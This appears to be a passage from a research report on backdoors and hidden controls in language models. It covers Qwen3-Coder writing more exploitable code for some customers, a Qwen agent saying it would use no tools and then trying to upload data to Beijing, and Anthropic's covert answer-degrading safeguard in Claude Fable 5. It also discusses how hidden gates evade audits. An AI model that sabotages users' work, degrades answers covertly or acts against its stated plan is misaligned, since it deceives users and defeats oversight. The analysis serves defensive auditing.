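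Two other comparisons showed differences in the same direction. The Hong Kong group's apps were 28% more likely to let any user read everyone else's secrets. When the prompt asked for secure code, the American contractor's apps were 27% more likely to be hackable than a neutral customer's, though this test used only 70 apps for each prompt. Booz Allen, a consulting firm, had earlier reported a much larger increase in vulnerable code, 130%, when Qwen3-Coder was told its customer was the US government. Hirundo counted only flaws that a working attack could exploit, which may explain part of the difference.

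Comparing two defence contractors is a good design because it rules out the possibility that the model writes different code for the defence industry in general. However, the comparison doesn't show whether the model wrote unusually bad code for the American contractor or unusually good code for the Chinese one. The test with the security instruction helps because it compares the American contractor with a neutral customer.

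Hirundo's researchers then altered the weights to remove what they call the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and all three gaps disappeared. They conclude that the vulnerability is in the weights. That seems right in the sense that no rule on Alibaba's servers could have caused the gaps, since the researchers ran the model on their own machines with the same settings each time.

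It is less clear that political alignment is the cause. The alteration may have made the model less sensitive to customers' names in general. Removing an unrelated subject from another copy of the model would test this. Hirundo sells this kind of alteration, so an independent replication would be valuable.

Even if political training caused the gaps, Alibaba may not have intended them. The model could have learned hostile associations from its training text and carried them over into code. The gaps would then be a vulnerability, like the tennis ball, rather than a backdoor.

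### The Qwen upload attempt

In October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported a single incident involving another Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*. Cohere had asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its visible reasoning that it would use no tools, but then looked around the test machine and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba storage address in Beijing. The upload failed because the machine had no route to the internet.

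ChinaTechNews' *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen model tried to send a file to Beijing* (2026) reports that such behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 calls across Cohere's tests, and that a clean rerun of the same prompt produced a normal detection rule. At one in 100,000, an auditor would need about 300,000 calls for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Cohere estimated that a service handling ten million agent turns could still have up to 100 such calls a week.

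In *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), the security company Check Point reports replaying the event 64 times. Each replay gave the model Cohere's recorded command, cut off just before the destination, and let the model finish it (Wes, *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, 2026). The model produced 52 different destinations, some of which weren't valid addresses. A backdoor built to send data to one fixed server should have produced the same address far more often.

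In a replay from an earlier point, swapping the order of two file-transfer tools changed how often the model later used the network. This is only weak evidence that the agent was confused, because a backdoor trigger can also depend on small details of wording.

The replays have a more serious limit, which Check Point acknowledges. The chance of an upload to Beijing can be written as

P(upload to Beijing) = P(starts an upload) × P(Beijing, given an upload)

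All 64 replays began after the model had started the upload, so they bear only on the last term. They can't show how often a fresh request leads to an upload, or what makes the model start one. The same limit applies to another experiment, in which Cohere had given the model the start of its own command hundreds of times and let it finish. In 23% to 36% of cases, the model tried an internal address that cloud servers use.

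The main alternative to a deliberate backdoor is a leftover from training. A model that practised as an agent on Alibaba's cloud might well have learned Alibaba addresses there and reproduced one in the wrong place. Cohere said it couldn't tell which explanation was right. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026) reports that outside researchers thought a leftover was more likely. Alibaba had not commented by October 27, according to Cornelißen's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026).

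Later tests on related models also made an accident seem more likely. The security company Zenity found the Beijing address in 253 of 31,000 completions from one Qwen3.8 model and in none from two Qwen3.6 models, so the newer training seems to have introduced it. That result fits a planted address as well as an accidental one. Vals AI, which evaluates models, found requests to an Alibaba address in its own records of Qwen3.8 models. The made-up links contained dates from when the models may have been in training, which is easier to explain if the address was a leftover than if someone planted it.

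Wes argues that a company can decide what to do about the model without settling this question first. The attempted upload was unsafe whatever caused it, and an agent that writes detection rules doesn't need to send files to arbitrary servers. Blocking those connections protects against both a backdoor and an agent's mistake.

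## Whether legitimate controls give malicious triggers cover

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that would make its answers less useful, without telling the user, when the system detected that someone was using it to develop a frontier language model. Anthropic had disclosed that the safeguard existed, and it dropped the secrecy within two days. Until then, a researcher who got a bad answer from Fable couldn't tell whether the cause was an ordinary mistake or the safeguard, and perhaps couldn't have told either from sabotage.

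### The hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives only to vetted partners. The difference is that Fable has extra safeguards, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes. At launch, classifiers worked openly in three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). When one fired, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user got a notice.

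The safeguard against frontier model development, by contrast, let Fable answer, but the server would limit its effectiveness "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" (the last usually means adapters). It covered requests for help building things such as pretraining pipelines, infrastructure for training on many machines, or specialised AI chips. Anthropic has since rewritten the passage quoted here, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original, which didn't specify which method applied to which requests or how much worse the answers would be.

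Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, they would account for less than 0.1% of the total, and the safeguard would have affected at least 30% of their requests. They probably sent more than average, which would lower that share. Even so, a laboratory building language models could have encountered the safeguard every day.

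Anthropic said it worried that Fable would speed up other developers, whose models might pose similar risks without similar safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but the customers it worried about most were the most willing to ignore those terms. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that a spokesperson also gave a national security reason, saying the safeguards would stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimise their chips.

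Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's reason for hiding the safeguard. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said it could target an invisible one more narrowly and release the model sooner, with very few false positives. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, explains that people can see from a visible downgrade exactly which requests the classifier catches, so the developer has to compensate by catching many more.

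*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* raises a good objection to this. If hiding a safeguard makes it harder to evade, Anthropic should also have hidden the ones for cybersecurity and biology, where misuse could do more damage. Anthropic most likely left those visible because it had been running classifiers in those areas for some time and trusted them to withstand probing. If so, hiding the new safeguard was a substitute for making it robust.

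### What the critics objected to

Some critics objected to the secrecy, while others, including Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction itself. Howard argued that Anthropic was still using its best model for frontier research while holding others back, so the frontier would advance anyway and power would become more concentrated (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

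The secrecy bothered a wider group, including safety researchers who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying the user is "categorically misaligned". He also asked why Anthropic hadn't simply used another classifier with a visible downgrade.

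Hidden safeguards also cause practical problems, which *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes. Anthropic's earlier classifiers often flagged innocent requests and improved partly because users complained, but users can't complain about false positives they don't know about. A hidden safeguard could also grow in scope without anyone outside Anthropic noticing, because users would see only that the model had become somewhat worse. Researchers working on safety training or interpretability couldn't tell whether their own work would trigger the safeguard, and many hesitated to use Fable at all.

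Mowshowitz makes the same point with a hypothetical safeguard that affects 0.03% of queries but makes people suspicious about 3% of them. At least 99 of every 100 suspicions would then be wrong, and users couldn't tell which. Mowshowitz would prefer a visible downgrade on 0.3% of queries, ten times as many, because everyone else would have no reason to worry. The 3% is a guess, but the comparison holds as long as suspicion spreads well beyond the affected queries, and the reaction in June suggests that it did.

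### The visible fallback

Anthropic reversed course late on Wednesday, June 10, the day after the launch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Requests about frontier model development would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and the API, through which programs use the model, would return a reason for each refusal. Anthropic called its original choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. The restriction itself remained, as Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* notes, so Howard's objection still applies.

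Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives. A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* had already been switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine learning paper. The commenter wrote that the work was good and that they knew about the switch only because of the notice.

Anthropic also edited the system card. According to the June 11 changelog, it replaced the description of the safeguard, removed a footnote about how well aligned the model was with the earlier version in place, and kept some material on model welfare. The new description doesn't mention steering vectors or adapters. On page 250, Anthropic writes only that the first version "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Readers of the current file can learn that the safeguard changed, but they need outside commentaries to find out what the first version was.

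According to the same page, early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, along with what Anthropic calls apparent distress. These problems might have revealed the safeguard to someone reading the model's written reasoning. The version Anthropic launched did not increase apparent distress over the unmodified model. Anthropic had good reasons to fix the prototypes, but a hidden control that disturbs the model less is probably also harder for anyone else to notice.

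The safeguard has stayed visible in later models. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 describes tests in which blocked requests about AI research and biology fell back to the newer Opus 5, and blocked cybersecurity requests fell back to Opus 4.8.

### The argument that controls give cover

The argument that legitimate controls help malicious triggers rests on three claims. The first is that benign gates are becoming common. The second is that detectors can find a gate but can't determine its purpose, so an auditor may mistake a malicious gate for a safeguard that misfired. The third is that the tools a company builds for safeguards can also be used for sabotage. Each claim is true in some settings, but the argument holds only in settings where all three are true.

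Benign gates are becoming more common at Anthropic. *Claude Opus 5* quotes the system card as saying that the model's default cyber safeguards resemble Fable 5's. By November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in biology or cybersecurity could apply for access to Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, confirms that the two models differ only in how permissive their safeguards are. So the same prompt sent to the same weights can now get different treatment depending on whether the sender is approved, much like the French rule for accounts in Quebec.

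However, most of these gates are in software around the model, so they can't cause false alarms in a scan of the model's weights. Those false alarms come from trained gates, which ordinary fine-tuning can already produce, as Petrowitsch and colleagues' harmless controls showed.

Detectors mostly can't determine an intervention's purpose, but the payload sometimes gives a clue. A vector that makes a model answer in French is unlikely to be a safeguard against building weapons. One that makes code slightly worse is much more ambiguous, because Anthropic deployed a legitimate control whose only effect was to make certain answers worse.

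A malicious gate could most easily be mistaken for a misfire where legitimate controls already misfire on harmless questions. During launch week, asking "What is protein?" was enough to get *Understanding AI*'s reporter downgraded to Opus 4.8.

The reporter was just trying the model out, and by the next day it answered the same question normally. Nobody had to wonder about sabotage, because people could read in the notice what had happened.

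Suppose a researcher had asked Fable for help with a training pipeline while the safeguard was still hidden, and got code with a subtle fault. The fault might have come from a mistake by the model, from the safeguard working as intended or misfiring on harmless academic work, or from something wrong with the model itself. Anthropic's risk assessment includes the possibility that a misaligned Claude would undermine research at other AI developers. Such sabotage would have affected the same customers as the approved safeguard and looked the same to them. It would therefore have had an innocent explanation, like the deniable backdoors that Thomas and Francillon describe. Mowshowitz notes the tension between wanting a model that never sabotages its users and adding a control that holds back its help.

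The tools for legitimate controls can also be used for malicious triggers. A company that builds such controls gains a working system that can change the answers selected customers receive, and staff who are used to running it. Repurposing that system might take only a new condition and a new vector. An outside attacker gains little from Anthropic's example, because researchers had already published the methods for conditional steering.

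Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* raises the concern that the machinery used for legitimate controls could also make an honest model less honest on a sensitive question, or make an impartial one favour a government, a single political party or a single person. Governments have pressed social media companies to hide or promote certain kinds of speech, and they could press AI companies in the same way. Forethought doesn't claim that any company has used the machinery like this.

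### What benign gates do to a detector

A made-up example shows how much cover common gates could provide. Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 systems, of which 10 contain a malicious gate. The detector flags 90% of systems that have any gate and 5% of those that have none. If b is the share of the other 990 systems with a benign gate, then the share of flags that are right is

9 / (9 + 990 × (0.9b + 0.05(1 − b)))

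With no benign gates, the detector flags 9 malicious systems and about 50 non-malicious ones, so about 15% of its flags are correct. If 60% of the non-malicious systems have benign gates, it flags the same 9 malicious systems but about 563 systems in total, so about 1.6% of its flags are correct.

| Benign gates among the other 990 systems | Malicious systems flagged | Innocent systems flagged | Share of flags that are right |
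|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 10% | 9 | 134 | 6.3% |
| 60% | 9 | 554 | 1.6% |

The detector still finds gates as well as it did before. Most of the drop in a flag's value occurs while benign gates are still uncommon, since even a 10% share cuts that value by more than half.

These numbers are illustrative, and the 60% should count only gates that the detector can pick up. A weight scan of downloaded models can't pick up Fable's safeguards or any other rule that runs on a server, so none of those count. When someone tests a model by comparing its answers from outside, hooks, hidden instructions and trained habits all count. Runtime controls therefore give malicious triggers much more cover against outside testing than against weight scans.

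In another respect, the example is too optimistic because it treats systems as either benign or malicious. If malicious systems are as likely as others to have legitimate safeguards, 6 of the 10 will contain both kinds of gate. An auditor who traces the flag to a documented safeguard and closes the case will miss the malicious one.

### Subtracting the declared gates

If operators declare their gates, an auditor with access can remove them from the comparison. Suppose that in the 60% case operators declare 95% of the benign gates and the auditor can switch these off completely. About 30 systems still have an undeclared benign gate. The detector now flags about 75 systems with no malicious trigger, down from 554, and the share of flags that are correct rises from 1.6% to 11%. Declaring every benign gate would bring that share back to 15%.

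This works for malicious gates in the weights, which keep running when the server's rules are off. A malicious hook may go off with everything else, and then the audit would miss it. To find a hook, the auditor should instead compare the production system with a separate copy that runs the approved weights and only the declared rules:

d(x) = h_production(x) − h_declared(x)

Suppose the declared rule adds (−1, 2) to prompts about the harvest moon, and someone has secretly added a second rule that adds (1, 1) to prompts about the first frost. A prompt that mentions both starts at (3, 2). The production system moves it to (3, 5), and a copy with only the declared rule moves it to (2, 4). Subtracting the second result from the first cancels the declared rule and leaves (1, 1), which is what the secret rule adds, so the declared rule does not hide the secret one.

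The weights still need separate tests, with the declared rules both on and off, because a gate like the one in Wang and colleagues' risk experiment exists only while the steering vector is on.

The card for Fable 5.1 gives a milder example of why the whole system needs testing, not just the weights. Anthropic ran its standard behavioural audit on the model, then ran a smaller version, of about 720 investigations per model, with the classifiers and fallbacks on. Scores were slightly worse on several measures in the second audit because the fallback model was less well aligned than Fable 5.1.

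Declarations help less when they are vague. If an operator declares a gate for "frontier model development", someone could hide a much wider condition behind that name. The auditor needs the actual rule, or enough test prompts on both sides of the gate's supposed boundary to check that it activates where the operator says it does.

### Logs and notices

A server can record each use of a runtime control, an advantage over trained controls that is missing from the argument about cover. A useful log entry would include the request, the rule that fired, the rule's version and what the rule changed. A trained backdoor leaves no such entry because the model does the same kind of arithmetic whether or not the trigger is present.

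An auditor with complete logs can use the approved weights to rerun requests that have no logged intervention. If the server also recorded its random choices, the answers should match apart from small numerical differences. The auditor would need to sample about 10,000 requests to reliably catch a secret rule as rare as Fable's safeguard, but wouldn't have to guess the payload. Mowshowitz reports that Fable came with a 30-day data retention policy, which Anthropic introduced to catch misuse. Such retention could also make these audits possible, with some loss of customer privacy.

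Whoever installs a secret rule can leave it out of the log. Notices to customers help because they create a second record outside the operator's control. According to the first Fable card, the API returns a category with each refusal, and some of Anthropic's own interfaces emit an event whenever a fallback occurs. A customer can save these refusal categories and fallback events and later compare them with the operator's log.

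Visible fallbacks also let people measure a safeguard's effect. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Mythos and Fable have the same weights, but Anthropic could explain the gap between them because 20.9% of Fable's trials had triggered a fallback to Opus. If the safeguard had been hidden, an outside tester would have seen a 3.7-point loss with no explanation.

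Visible blocks may also have helped to correct mistakes. By August, Anthropic had cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Users could see each block, so their complaints probably played some part.

Visible fallback removes most of the ambiguity about whether a declared safeguard caused a bad output. If the notices are reliable and a user gets bad code without one, the safeguard wasn't the cause. Another gate that produces no notice could still be responsible, but a malicious gate would lose its main cover, because an unannounced change could no longer pass as normal practice.

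### Whether visible safeguards are too easy to probe

Anthropic's original defence still needs an answer, because a notice does help people get around a safeguard. Suppose someone has 1,024 prompts, ordered from plainly harmless to plainly prohibited, and wants to know where the gate starts to open. With a notice, they can find that point using ten prompts, by testing the middle one, discarding half of the list and repeating.

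Without a notice, they have to judge from the quality of the answers. If the safeguard lowers the share of answers that work from 60% to 40%, they need about 95 answers to each of two prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Finding the boundary would take roughly 1,000 answers instead of 10, and someone would have to check whether each one works.

A factor of 100 is a real obstacle for an individual, but much less of one for a rival laboratory that can generate and test code automatically. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* expected Chinese developers to recognise the degraded answers within hours. Another doubted it, because those developers would never have seen Fable's full ability on such work. But they could have compared its answers with Opus 4.8's, and would have had good reason to be suspicious wherever Fable, the stronger model, did worse.

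Honest auditors face the same difficulty. They also need 1,000 answers instead of 10, and they usually have less money than the adversaries Anthropic had in mind. A hidden safeguard is protected from evasion because outsiders can't tell when it operates, but this also gives cover to a malicious gate. A developer can't keep this protection and remove the cover unless it gives auditors access that other outsiders don't have.

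Visible safeguards can also be fairly strong. Mowshowitz reports that about 2,000 private submissions attacking Fable produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that works on a wide range of requests, though the UK AI Security Institute got Mythos 5 to help with a single cyberattack query in a few hours and with longer tasks after two days. This strength comes with false alarms. According to Mowshowitz, around 5% of ordinary queries set off Fable's safeguards, but this figure covers all the areas together, so it isn't directly comparable with 0.03%.

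On balance, the visible design seems better for a restriction like this one. A false positive gives the user a somewhat weaker model for one request, and a user who knows about it can go elsewhere. Hiding a safeguard would be easier to justify if one successful attack could cause a catastrophe. But that is most plausible in biology, and Anthropic made its safeguards there visible from the start.

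### Pledges and system specs

Forethought proposes that AI companies pledge not to use undisclosed, conditional interventions that degrade or alter answers. An employee who found one could then reasonably report it, just as they could report a breach of the company's published rules for its models.

A pledge against undisclosed interventions might have allowed Anthropic's original safeguard, because Anthropic announced the policy in the system card and hid only the individual cases. Forethought partly closes this gap by asking for prominent disclosure. Fable's disclosure would have failed that test, because the description was on page 13 of a 319-page document and the launch announcement listed only the three visible areas. This limited disclosure makes the original safeguard a borderline case under the working definition of a backdoor, which depends on the consent of the people who rely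 on the model. A stronger pledge would also promise a notice each time an intervention changes an answer.

Forethought's other proposal is a "system spec", which would take the standards that companies already publish for their models' behavior and apply them to everything between the user's prompt and the answer. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is one such set of standards. Under the constitution, according to Forethought, Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. Anthropic says it aims for all its "other guidance and training" to be consistent with the constitution. But a steering vector that the server adds later is neither training nor guidance in the ordinary sense, so it is unclear whether the constitution covers it.

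To help an auditor, a system spec would need to list each kind of gate, what it changes, whether the user is notified, and when the rule was in force. The dates matter because descriptions can change, as when Anthropic edited the Fable card to remove methods it had listed. A customer who wants to know in December whether a safeguard affected work done on June 10 needs the rules from June 10, including the methods later removed.

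Publishing the full list of conditions would make safeguards easier to evade, but the company could publish the categories and give the exact conditions only to auditors. Similarly, customers can consent to a secret safety string without knowing its tokens.

The strongest reason for a system spec may be its effect inside the company. When hidden interventions are routine, an engineer who finds an unfamiliar gate in the serving code has little reason to ask about it. A list of every approved gate would give the engineer a reason to investigate any gate that isn't on it. This would help against a rogue employee or an intruder as well as a dishonest employer, but only if someone reads the code.

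Neither proposal helps much if a company is willing to lie. Forethought describes the protection from such pledges as rather weak and expects third-party checks to replace them eventually. The hardware attestation that Camargo proposes would fit well with a system spec, because the signed record would show whether the service was running any rules not listed in the spec.

Even perfect attestation would verify only the software and the identity of the weights. A service could prove that it runs exactly the approved model and declared rules, but that model could still contain a trained backdoor.
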